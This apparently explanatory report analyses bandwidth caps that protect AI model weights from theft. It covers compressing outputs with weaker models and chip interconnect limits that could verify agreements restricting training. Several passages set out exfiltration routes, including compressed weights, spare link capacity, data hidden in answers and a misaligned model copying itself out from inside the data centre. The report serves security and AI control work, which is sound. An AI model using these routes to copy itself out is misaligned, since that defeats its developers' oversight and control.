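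Supporters of light, compliant robots point out that many jobs need little force. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that low inertia, smooth shapes and yielding parts can make collisions less severe, and that keeping robots too far from people can prevent useful physical help. ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot for assembling small parts, shows that harmless contact doesn't require slow movement. It already met the contact limits at full speed, so Lucci and colleagues had to reduce those limits to a tenth of their normal values to test their speed-limiting method on it. But each of YuMi's arms can lift only half a kilogram, which is enough for a shirt or a cup but not a full saucepan.

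For arms in the home, the case for light designs seems stronger. Most things that people pick up around the house weigh less than 6 kilograms, and much housework isn't urgent. Neither side has counted chores by the force they need, so the share that a light arm could do is a guess. For legs, the sceptics are right about current designs, because an adult-sized walking humanoid can injure someone by falling, however weak its arms are.

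Some heavy jobs do not need a strong robot. A ceiling hoist can lift a person from bed with a slow winch and a sling, which a weak robot could help to fasten. A heavy door can have its own powered opener. Each machine makes only one kind of movement, so its designer has far fewer dangerous cases to consider than the designer of a strong humanoid. The hoist would still need safeguards if the AI could operate it.

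## How slow must a network link be to keep an AI model from being copied out?

A data link is easier to analyse than a robot arm. The harm is a copy of the weights leaving the building, so the threshold in condition 1 is the size of the weights file. The hardware only has to limit how many bits the link can send out.

The weights of a leading AI model fill terabytes, while a page of the text it writes takes about 3 kilobytes. A network link could therefore be fast enough to carry the model's answers but too slow for a thief to send out the weights, even one who controlled every computer in the data centre. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that this difference might make weights much easier to protect than most secrets. Many other things thieves steal, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, are small enough to pass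 through a slow link before anyone notices, so slowing the link barely protects them.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes limiting how much data can leave through a few cables, so that a defender does not have to keep attackers out of a large and complicated network. Greenblatt suggests using cables that physically cannot exceed a set upload rate. Copying the weights would then take a long time even if all the monitoring failed.

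### How long a copy takes

The time needed to send a model through a link is

time = size in bits / (compression factor × link rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The formula assumes the thief uses the link's full capacity. A real thief would probably get less, because users would notice if their answers stopped arriving or became strange, but a defender who wants a guarantee can't count on that.

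A model with one trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, occupies 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or 2 terabytes. Sending an uncompressed copy takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good home fibre connection, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that lossy compression, which discards some detail, can shrink a model about sixteenfold with little loss of ability. This would reduce the example model to 10¹² bits, which would take about 12 days to copy out at 1 megabit per second.

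The table gives the times for other links. The last column uses a factor of 100, the top of the range that Brown and colleagues give.

| Link rate | No compression | Sixteenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 5.1 years | 116 days | 19 days |
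| 10 kbit/s | 51 years | 3.2 years | 185 days |

The evidence for sixteenfold compression is limited. It comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights, which the team compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a factor of about 14. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, although the team retrained it much less after compression. The team extrapolated the highest compression factors from a model with 70 billion weights. Its compressed weights closely matched the originals, but the team did not fully test what the compressed model could still do.

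Defenders should still plan for a high compression factor. Thieves can improve their methods, larger models seemed to compress better in these tests, and a damaged copy of a dangerous model may still be dangerous. Defenders also have little control over the factor. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, it became only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress.

### Choosing the cap

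A developer can start from how long the model will be worth stealing. If the link cannot carry a full copy in that time, the theft fails even if nobody ever notices it. Rearranging the formula gives

highest safe link rate = size in bits / (compression factor × useful life)

For the trillion-weight model, with sixteenfold compression and a useful life of two years, the cap is about 16 kilobits per second, less than a third of the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. If the thief could not compress the weights, the cap could be about 250 kilobits per second.

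The useful life of a copied model is hard to estimate. For a commercial rival, it ends when equally good models are cheap or free. For someone who wants help building a weapon, even an old model may remain useful until an equally capable one is freely available. A new version does not necessarily mean the copying has to start over, because if the developer has changed only a small part of the weights, most of a half-finished copy may still be usable.

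As a partial remedy, Greenblatt suggests regularly rearranging the weights in a way that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces a thief copied at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a version of this defence and found that a thief could easily undo it for a single layer of a model, though recovering a whole model appeared much harder.

A developer that expects to notice a theft in progress can allow a faster link, because the copying only has to take longer than finding the thief and disconnecting the cable. If the developer could always do both within 30 days, the cap for the same model could be about 390 kilobits per second.

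In practice, nobody can promise to notice by a certain day. Brown and colleagues therefore treat detection as a matter of chance. If the defender has a probability p of noticing on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T

where T is the number of days the copy takes. They assume that a careful thief can keep p down to 0.1 percent. A 185-day theft would then succeed 83 percent of the time, and a 12-day theft 99 percent. If p were 1 percent, the thief's chances would be 16 and 89 percent.

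The next table shows the bandwidth cap that would give the defender a 95 percent chance of noticing the theft before it finishes, again assuming a trillion weights and sixteenfold compression.

| Chance of noticing each day | Time the copy must take | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 years | 3.9 kbit/s |
| 1% | 298 days | 39 kbit/s |
| 10% | 28 days | 410 kbit/s |

The calculation leaves out that a thief who sends data faster is probably easier to spot, which helps the defender. But it also assumes that the monitoring keeps working. Monitoring depends on software and people, and an intruder who controls the computers may be able to falsify the records. For containment, it is therefore safer to base the cap on the useful life, because the result then depends only on the hardware and the size of the file.

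The cap also has to apply to the combined bandwidth of all the links. Suppose a company runs the trillion-weight model in 20 data centres, each with its own 1-megabit link. A thief with access to all 20 centres could copy a different twentieth of the weights from each and finish in 14 hours instead of 12 days.

### Why smaller models are harder to protect

Smaller models take proportionally less time to copy. With sixteenfold compression, a model with 10 billion weights would take less than three hours to copy at 1 megabit per second. To make copying take two years, the link could carry only about 160 bits per second, or roughly three or four words of plain text per second, shared among all users.

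A thief might therefore try to use the data centre's own chips to train a small imitation of the large model, then steal the imitation. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

Smaller models also tend to produce more output for their size. Greenblatt starts from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. They found that a developer gets the most capable model for a given training budget by using about 20 tokens of training text per weight. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. If a developer expected its best model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training, it would usually do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expects a leading model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in its lifetime as it was trained on, and perhaps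 fewer than it was trained on.

This still allows a great deal of output. By the Chinchilla rule, a trillion-weight model would train on 20 trillion tokens. If it then wrote as many tokens for users, at 16 bits per token, the output would be 20 times the size of its weights and 320 times the size of a sixteenfold-compressed copy.

Greenblatt responds that most of the tokens a model processes are input, which doesn't have to leave the building. The model's intermediate reasoning can often stay inside too, and the developer can compress the answers before sending them. The problem is much worse for cheap, popular models. Developers train them on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, which makes them capable for their size, and then run them for huge numbers of users. Greenblatt names GPT-3.5 Turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model of the time, as a probable example.

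How slow the link can be depends heavily on how well the output is compressed. In the 2024 proposal, Greenblatt guessed that GPT-6 would have 100 terabytes of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Greenblatt optimistically assumed that compression could reduce these to 0.1 bits each, for a total of 10 terabytes, or a tenth of the size of the weights. At 16 bits per token, the books would take 1,600 terabytes.

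The guess about size may also have been too high for today's leading models. In February 2026 Anthropic described the weights it protects as "multi-terabyte", which suggests a size closer to the 2-terabyte example than to 100 terabytes. For a 2-terabyte model, even the compressed books would be five times the size of the weights.

How slow the link can be also depends on the kind of output it carries. Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of text a day come to 240,000 bits per user, whereas half an hour of video comes to 9 billion. A link that can carry video to many people can also be used to copy the weights out quickly. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, speech and video, so that only text has to cross the capped link.

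### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of letting a developer prevent theft fairly cheaply, unless the attacker got past the data centre's physical security, for example by carrying out a thumb drive. Greenblatt also gave a 60 percent chance that limiting uploads and putting real effort into compressing outputs would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee.

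These are one person's guesses. Greenblatt had spent 30 to 50 hours on the idea, does not claim to be a security expert and had not asked specialists to review the write-up. The answer also depends on how many tokens each model generates, which developers mostly do not disclose.

Later work on compression makes the strong version look harder to achieve. Redwood Research allowed for thieves compressing the weights, but only as "some constant factor". Losing a factor of 16 to compression is significant when the margin in Greenblatt's own optimistic example was a factor of 10. The strong version is more likely to work if a developer uses its best model mainly for its own research, because then much less data has to leave the building.

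### Anthropic's outbound caps

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, recommended physical limits on the bandwidth between systems that hold model weights and the outside world. It also defined five security levels. The highest, SL5, should be able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hackers, who work for a few powerful states. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that this level was "currently not possible", and cites it as an example of why one company cannot meet the strictest security goals alone.

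When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual. The cap is based on the time needed to detect a theft rather than on the model's useful life. Anthropic said it expected to reach limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network.

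Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the measure experimental and describes it as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. It also reports that limiting outbound traffic improved the company's ability to detect intruders, because the company first had to find out what was leaving its systems. The protections target criminals, corporate spies and similar attackers, but do not cover state hackers who single out the company or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

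Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 listed the outbound controls first among ten notable security measures. It described them as "network-level restrictions" that make theft slower and easier to detect, but did not claim that they prevent it. The report did not specify whether fixed hardware or a changeable setting enforces the limit. It gave no rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

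The next report still listed the limits, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about it on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six. The company also said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet stop state attackers who use novel methods. It expected protection to get harder as its models run on more providers' computers, some less secure than others.

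In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it now plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". On 19 October it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to learn how much they would reduce productivity. It had not focused on equally strict physical security. The public version of its roadmap sets no goal for capping outbound data, but customers of an isolated model would still need to receive its answers, so Anthropic would have to decide how much data may leave.

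### The SL5 draft standard

A hardware cap is central to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what a developer would have to build to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that worked with security staff from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

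The developer's systems would sit on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the draft places "weight enclaves", the only areas where computers may handle the protected weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware caps the outbound data rate so that copying the weights would take a thief unacceptably long, "even if attempts go undetected". The draft also proposes monitoring, with the hardware cap as a backstop if monitoring fails.

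Data too large for the capped link has to travel on encrypted disks. This could be a serious problem for a developer that spreads one training run over several sites, since the draft bans direct network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange training updates once a day on physical media, but acknowledge that such training may be infeasible.

The draft states that the cap assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where this is false, the developer needs other controls. The assumption is safer here than for a public chatbot, because the draft is mainly for a company whose models do its internal research, and nothing on the isolated network is open to the public. A model can also send a short experimental plan out of the enclave for weaker models to carry out elsewhere on the network. The draft gives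 no rate for the cap, leaving it as an open question to settle according to the size of the model and the expected attacker.

Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might try to copy itself out, and they class this as a form of insider threat. The first version contains no measures specific to this threat because they think defences against states overlap substantially with those against a misaligned model. Later versions will probably address it more directly.

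Leaving out such measures makes little difference to the cap itself, because a link carries the same number of bits whoever sends them. Other parts of the design work less well against a misaligned model. Background checks and locked doors can keep a spy away from the weights, but the model is already inside the enclave and writes the outputs that the link carries. The developer should therefore assume that a misaligned model could start copying itself out over the link on its first day, and base the cap on the model's useful life rather than on how soon someone might notice.

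## How much useful output fits through a slow link?

A bandwidth cap that protects a model's weights is useful to a developer only if the model's answers fit through it. Language models choose each token from a fixed list of roughly 100,000, so sending a token's place in the list takes about 16 bits. A 1-megabit-per-second link can therefore carry about 62,500 tokens per second, or 5.4 billion a day.

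The number of people the link can serve depends on how they use the model. At Brown and colleagues' figure of 240,000 bits for ten pages, the link could send ten pages a day to 360,000 people. Agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves and operate other software, need far more bandwidth. In the blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg of Harvard University roughly estimates that about 20 AI safety researchers using coding agents and similar tools drew a total of about 5 gigabytes of output a week. That is 36 megabytes per person per day, or 1,200 times as much as ten pages.

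The table assumes that people spread their use evenly over the day. The slowest link runs at about the bandwidth cap that would protect a trillion-weight model for two years against a thief who can compress the weights sixteenfold.

| Link rate | Tokens per second | People who read ten pages a day | Heavy users of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kbit/s | 1,000 | 5,800 | 5 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 62,500 | 360,000 | 300 |
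| 1 Gbit/s | 62.5 million | 360 million | 300,000 |

Large providers need a much faster link. In October 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that the interfaces that let other software use its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. This was more than four times the rate a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). At 16 bits each, 32 billion tokens a minute come to 8.5 gigabits per second.

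Much of this is presumably input, which does not have to leave the building. A commenter on Rinberg's post estimates that about 10 percent of the tokens processed are output, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In Rinberg's tally, the researchers sent in about 20 times as much data as they got back. If a tenth of Alphabet's tokens are output, sending the answers would take about 850 megabits per second.

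### Greenblatt's argument about lifetime output

Greenblatt's proposal limits the total amount of data that leaves, rather than the rate. If everything a model writes in its lifetime takes up less space than its weights, the developer can set the cap below the size of the weights and still let all the output through. Even a thief who controlled every computer inside could then never send out a full copy of the weights.

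Greenblatt expects a developer's best model to come close to meeting this condition, because a developer that expected very heavy use would train a better model. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a trillion weights is trained on 20 trillion tokens. If it processes as many tokens in use, and 5 to 10 percent of them are output, it writes 1 to 2 trillion tokens, or one or two per weight. A token and an uncompressed weight each take about 16 bits, so the output is about as large as the model.

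Greenblatt gives the example of a short book for every person on Earth, which would total 800 trillion tokens. With optimistic compression, the books would take up a tenth as much space as GPT-6's weights. Greenblatt estimates those weights at 100 terabytes, assuming 1 terabyte for GPT-4 and a tenfold increase with each generation.

Greenblatt later checked the number of tokens against a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them, it produced about 2 trillion tokens in six months. If use grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would write 200 trillion, a quarter of the tokens in the books.

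AI usage has since reached the scale that Greenblatt chose as an obviously massive example. Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, up from 480 trillion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). If a tenth of these are output, Google's models produce the equivalent of the 8 billion books in two and a half months.

These totals cover all of Google's models, but the argument is only about the best one. Google seems to give fewer people access to its strongest models. Rijo reports that since 9 October free users of the Gemini app have had access only to Flash-Lite, one of the company's lighter models. Google initially restricted Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its strongest frontier model, to a group of trusted cyber defenders. The total text written by a model with so few users may well be smaller than the model itself, but the argument fails for a popular model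 such as Flash-Lite.

Agents read much more than they write, which helps keep their output small, but how much of it has to cross the link depends on where they work. If the files and programs an agent uses are inside the data centre, only the finished work has to leave. If they are on a customer's computer, every command the agent gives has to cross the link. Models may also write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, but this adds less traffic because the user usually needs only the answer.

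Images and video are harder to fit through the link. A one-megabyte picture takes 8 million bits, as much as 500,000 tokens. Brown and colleagues advise putting the language model and the image generator on separate servers. The language model could then send a description of perhaps 100 tokens to an image generator on the other side of the link, which would draw the picture. This works only if the developer can accept losing the image generator, and if the language model does not draw the pictures itself. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggests using weak models to compress and decompress images and sound, which might also help to filter out suspicious data.

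### When a day's traffic is as large as the model

Rinberg estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about a terabyte. A link fast enough to serve the company's customers could therefore carry the whole model out in a day. This is a serious objection to upload limits for any widely used model.

The post bases its estimate of OpenAI's traffic on OpenRouter's trillion tokens a day, which it wrongly converts to 500 gigabytes. At the post's own 2 bytes per token, they come to 2 terabytes. Correcting this raises the OpenAI estimate to 4 terabytes a day. But the post also assumes that half the tokens are output. If the true share is a tenth, the corrected estimate is 0.8 terabytes, close to the original figure.

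Google's total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month implies heavier traffic. If 10 percent of those tokens were output, they would amount to about 21 terabytes of text a day, roughly ten times the size of a 2-terabyte model.

Defenders of upload limits reply that no single link carries all this traffic. If Google divided it equally among ten data centres, each would send out about 2 terabytes a day and could have its own cap. A thief in one data centre would need about a day to copy a 2-terabyte model, rather than just over two hours. The figure of ten is a guess, and a company with more sites could set a lower cap at each.

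The reply assumes that the thief controls only one site and so can't collect a different part of the file from each of several sites. That is plausible if the sites have separate administrators and software. It is less plausible if the model itself is trying to escape, because the model is already running at every site that serves customers, though its copies would still have to agree on which part each should send.

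A thief who took over a whole link would cut off the customers who depend on it, and somebody would notice within minutes. A careful thief would use only the spare capacity, which exists because traffic rises and falls during the day and the developer has to set the cap above the average. If a site sends 2 terabytes a day through a link that can carry 3, a thief could send another terabyte a day without slowing most customers' answers.

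To send more than this, the thief would have to hide data in real answers without making them strange, and Greenblatt thinks this would be slow. This makes theft harder even when the output is larger than the model.

### Compressing text with a weaker model

A developer can lower the cap without losing customers by compressing the answers. Greenblatt's method uses a weak language model that the developer would not mind losing, with one copy inside the protected data centre and an identical copy outside. For GPT-5, Greenblatt suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the weak model. It works as follows:

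1. A computer outside the boundary passes the user's question to the strong model inside, which writes an answer.
2. At each token of the answer, the inner copy of the weak model calculates how probable every possible next token is.
3. An encoder uses these probabilities to turn the answer into a short string of bits, which crosses the link.
4. The outer copy of the weak model has the same question and the same earlier tokens, so it calculates the same probabilities. A decoder uses them to recover each token in turn.

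A token to which the weak model gave probability p costs

−log₂p bits

A token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit to send, one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 takes about 10 bits. A token can take less than one bit because the encoder uses arithmetic coding, which encodes the answer as a whole. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each token, narrows it to a slice whose width is proportional to the token's probability. It then sends just enough binary digits to identify a point in the last slice. Predictable tokens barely narrow the interval, so they add very little to the message's length.

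Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the weak model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 90 tokens and 0.1 to each of the other 10. The first 90 take 1.3 bits in total and the other 10 take 33. The whole answer takes about 35 bits, compared with 1,600 without compression.

The method also makes theft a little harder to hide. A language model can predict stolen weights little better than random data, so weights disguised as an answer would take up far more of the link than ordinary text of the same length.

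When messages are this small, their packaging can take more bits than their content. The standard headers on an internet packet take at least 320 bits. Greenblatt proposes a special protocol that sends about ten tokens at a time for each of 128 users, with one short label for the whole batch. At 0.1 bits per token, the text in such a message would take only about 130 bits.

Fabien Roger tested the compression in an experiment that Redwood Research published with the proposal. Roger trained a large model on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, then trained a smaller model to imitate the large model's answers. Using the smaller model's predictions, new answers from the large model could be compressed to less than 1 bit per token. This number fell as both models grew while the gap in size between them stayed the same. The results suggested that reaching 0.1 bits per token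 was unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write more predictably.

The models were small, and the larger one always chose its most probable next token, which makes its text easier to predict than a typical chatbot's more varied answers. Even at 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up 100 terabytes, the size Greenblatt guessed for GPT-6.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested the idea on real conversations between people and chatbots. They sorted the conversations by topic and trained a small set of extra weights for each of ten topics, which they added to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Mistral alone compressed new text to 18 percent of its original size, and adding the set for the text's topic reduced that to 9 percent, or about 1.4 bits per token. Computer code improved most, from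 28 to 10 percent.

The developer doesn't need to identify the topic perfectly. A program that saw only the user's prompt picked the right topic 55 percent of the time but still compressed the text to 10 percent of its original size. Many of the wrong choices did little harm because all the topics share ordinary features of language.

At 1.4 bits per token, a 1-megabit link carries about 700,000 tokens per second, eleven times as many as before. The answers from Alphabet's interfaces would fit into about 75 megabits per second instead of 850. This compression helps customers, but a thief who can compress the weights sixteenfold gains slightly more than the defender does.

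Both copies of the weak model must also calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different chips, or the same chip handling a different batch of requests, can round numbers differently, and a tiny mismatch can garble the rest of the answer. A developer can use matching hardware and settings on both sides, or restart the encoding at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block. Rinberg and colleagues still regard reliable decoding across different machines as an open problem.

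### Shorter answers and yes-or-no questions

Most users don't need the model's exact words, so a developer can also shorten the answer before compressing it. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, to solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long, but their denser text was harder to predict, so the compressed size fell only by about half, from 7.3 to 3.9 percent of the original. Writing ten short versions and sending the most compressible one reduced it to 3.4 percent.

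Choosing the most compressible version hardly affected accuracy, but the team did not measure whether the text was still clear or useful for learning. A student trying to understand a proof may need the words the rewrite removes.

The team's most extreme method sends only ten bits. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, attempts the problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku uses the answers to revise its work. The questions don't have to cross the link, because a copy of Haiku inside the boundary can produce the same ones. A full answer from Opus averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, depending on the test, so ten bits are at most 0.4 percent of its size.

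The table shows the percentage of problems that Haiku solved after the ten questions, counting only those that Haiku got wrong at first and a stronger model got right. For comparison, the team repeated the procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, so that no information came from Opus.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers (%) | Opus answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 |
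| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| MBPP, basic programming | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

According to the paper's summary, ten questions recover 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the models on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. Most of this improvement came from making Haiku check its work. Across all 557 problems, Haiku solved about 118 when Opus answered the questions and about 107 when Haiku answered them itself. The ten bits from Opus therefore added only about 11 solutions, most of them in geometry, school mathematics and the expert questions.

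Even this may be too favourable, because the team let Opus consult the correct solution when it answered. In real use, a strong model would have to rely on its own solution, which might be wrong.

In the transcripts, Opus answered yes to every question in 31 percent of the problems that Haiku recovered, so Haiku found the mistake just by rechecking its work. In another 37 percent, most answers were yes, but one or two exposed a misunderstanding, such as what "10 times more than" meant in a word problem. When the method failed, Haiku had often asked about each step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, or about irrelevant details of a program. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

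Better questions might help more. When Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, the share that Haiku solved rose to 51.5 percent in programming and 13.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. But Haiku could not have predicted those questions, so Opus would have had to send them over the link too, which would have taken far more than ten bits.

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which fits into ten bits, so Opus could have sent the answer itself instead of ten yes-or-no replies. Those replies helped Haiku with only 6.9 percent of the AIME problems. Yes-or-no questions make more sense for a long program or an explanation, which has no short final answer.

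A developer could combine the methods by having the protected data centre run its own copy of the weak model, check whether ten bits are enough, and send a short rewrite or the full compressed text if they are not. Rinberg's post says that the question method is not ready for production use because it fails on many problems. For now, a developer planning a link should probably count on about 1.4 bits per token for ordinary conversation, and less only where a brief answer will do. A link that carries only yes-or-no answers may also make it harder for a model to manipulate people.

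### Keeping the work inside the boundary

A slow link can carry more useful output if data that isn't needed outside stays inside. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues suggests removing the model's reasoning before an answer crosses the link and sending summaries instead of raw results. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the data sent by a factor of 41. Similarly, if a model writes several answers and another program on the inside chooses the best, only that one has to cross the link.

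The drawback is that people outside cannot read the reasoning, which may contain the first sign that a model is misbehaving. Greenblatt suggests having a second AI inside the data centre watch the outputs and flag suspicious ones for people to review. The developer would also have to store the reasoning inside the data centre, because the model may need it later in the same conversation.

Researchers can work inside the boundary too. Greenblatt describes an inner data centre for the weights and an intermediate one next to it for approved researchers, each with a limit on how much data it can send out. The researchers could then run huge numbers of queries without using the outside link. Greenblatt also suggests subsidising outside customers who move their heaviest work there.

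According to Thiergart and colleagues, the work that must happen inside a weight enclave includes research into how a model works internally. Other staff may use remote offices, but each office must meet the standard's physical security requirements. These restrictions make everyday work slower and more expensive, and each person with access to the enclave is another possible insider threat.

The cap causes the most trouble for a developer that wants to train one model at several sites. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine the changes. Each update contains a number for every weight, so an update for a trillion-weight model at 16 bits per number is 2 terabytes, the same size as the model. A link slow enough to protect the weights is therefore too slow for the updates. At 16 kilobits per second, one uncompressed update would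 take about 32 years, and a large training run may need many thousands of them.

This is why the SL5 draft warns that such training may be infeasible. It suggests daily exchanges on physical media for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. A three-month run would then have about 90 exchanges, and the copies could diverge between exchanges.

A fast encrypted link between the sites would avoid the delay, but anyone who tapped the cable and broke the encryption could collect the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryption devices in a row could secure such a link against a state. If the devices can't, the developer may have to train at a single site with enough chips and electricity for the whole run.

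## Can slow links between chips prevent training while allowing use?

Slow links inside a data centre could let a developer run its existing models while making it impractical to train a large new one. Governments might want this under an agreement to halt or limit AI development. Each country would then need to verify that the others were keeping their commitments, according to *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Countries would probably accept a limit that allows ordinary use more readily than one that switches their chips off.

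An interconnect limit caps the data rate between groups of AI chips, called pods, with the aim of preventing training while allowing use. Chips within a pod exchange data at full speed, but the links between pods are slow.

### Why training needs faster links

Like separate training sites, pods that train a model together each work on their own copy and have to keep combining their changes. In ordinary training, they do this at every step by averaging their gradients, which are lists with one proposed change for each weight. Copies that serve users don't need this averaging, because their weights stay the same.

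Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At 2 bytes per number, its gradient is

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² bytes

A pod has to send this much at every step and receive as much again. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, or on the order of 10¹¹. For inference, they assume a pod of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at 2 bytes per token:

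72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic. Both estimates are rough, but they would have to be off by a factor of thousands for the two rates to be close. A cap of 10 megabytes per second would be more than enough for text, but sending one gradient would take 37 hours.

### From fixed sets to switchable links

The idea goes back to Kulp and colleagues (2024), who proposed a "fixed set", a small group of tightly connected chips that is hard to network with chips outside the group. Manufacturers would build this limit into the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed a version for chips already in use. Special networking equipment would have a physical switch with a fast and a slow setting, and inspectors and security cameras would confirm which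 setting was in use. Inspectors would not need to see the developer's code, data or weights.

Scher and Thiergart based their example on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and pods of 128 chips. Ordinary training would need 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, while reading users' text would need only 85 kilobytes per second. Low-communication training reduces traffic by having copies of the model exchange updates less often and compress them. Based on earlier research, Scher and Thiergart guessed that each method could cut training traffic by up to a factor of 100. Using both would cut it 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second.

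They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second), which would still make such training about 100 times slower. A slowdown is enough to prevent training, since a run may be ruined if each update takes ten hours to pass between chips. An outbound cap against theft has to prevent even one complete copy of the weights, so it fails if a thief can copy them in ten hours.

Developers can also divide one model's layers among several pods, which pass on intermediate results instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculated that under their cap this setup could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the results were compressed a hundredfold, compared with about 2.6 million tokens per second in Llama's training.

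The main practical problem is loading a model. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama would take about 75 days, so the switch would have to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps one every 48 hours. The switch would also let a country that left the agreement restore the fast links almost at once.

*Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the 2022 US export controls on AI chips relied too heavily on the speed of connections between chips. Officials failed to foresee how easily companies could get around this limit, partly because a chip's link speed could be a setting that someone changes after the sale. A limit on link speed in a data centre has an advantage over the export rule if inspectors can examine the actual connections.

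### The July 2026 experiment

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of the idea on real chips. They used a 100-gigabit link to connect two computers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A program on each computer measured the traffic between them.

For training, they adjusted two existing language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights, on web text. For inference, they ran a 70-billion-weight language model, an image generator and a model that makes five-second videos. They also trained the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, a 2023 method that needs little communication between computers. Each of the two computers trained its own copy for 500 steps before they averaged their changes.

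| Work | Traffic between the computers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s, with almost nothing between them |
| Generating images, one every two seconds | Bursts of up to about 700 kB/s |
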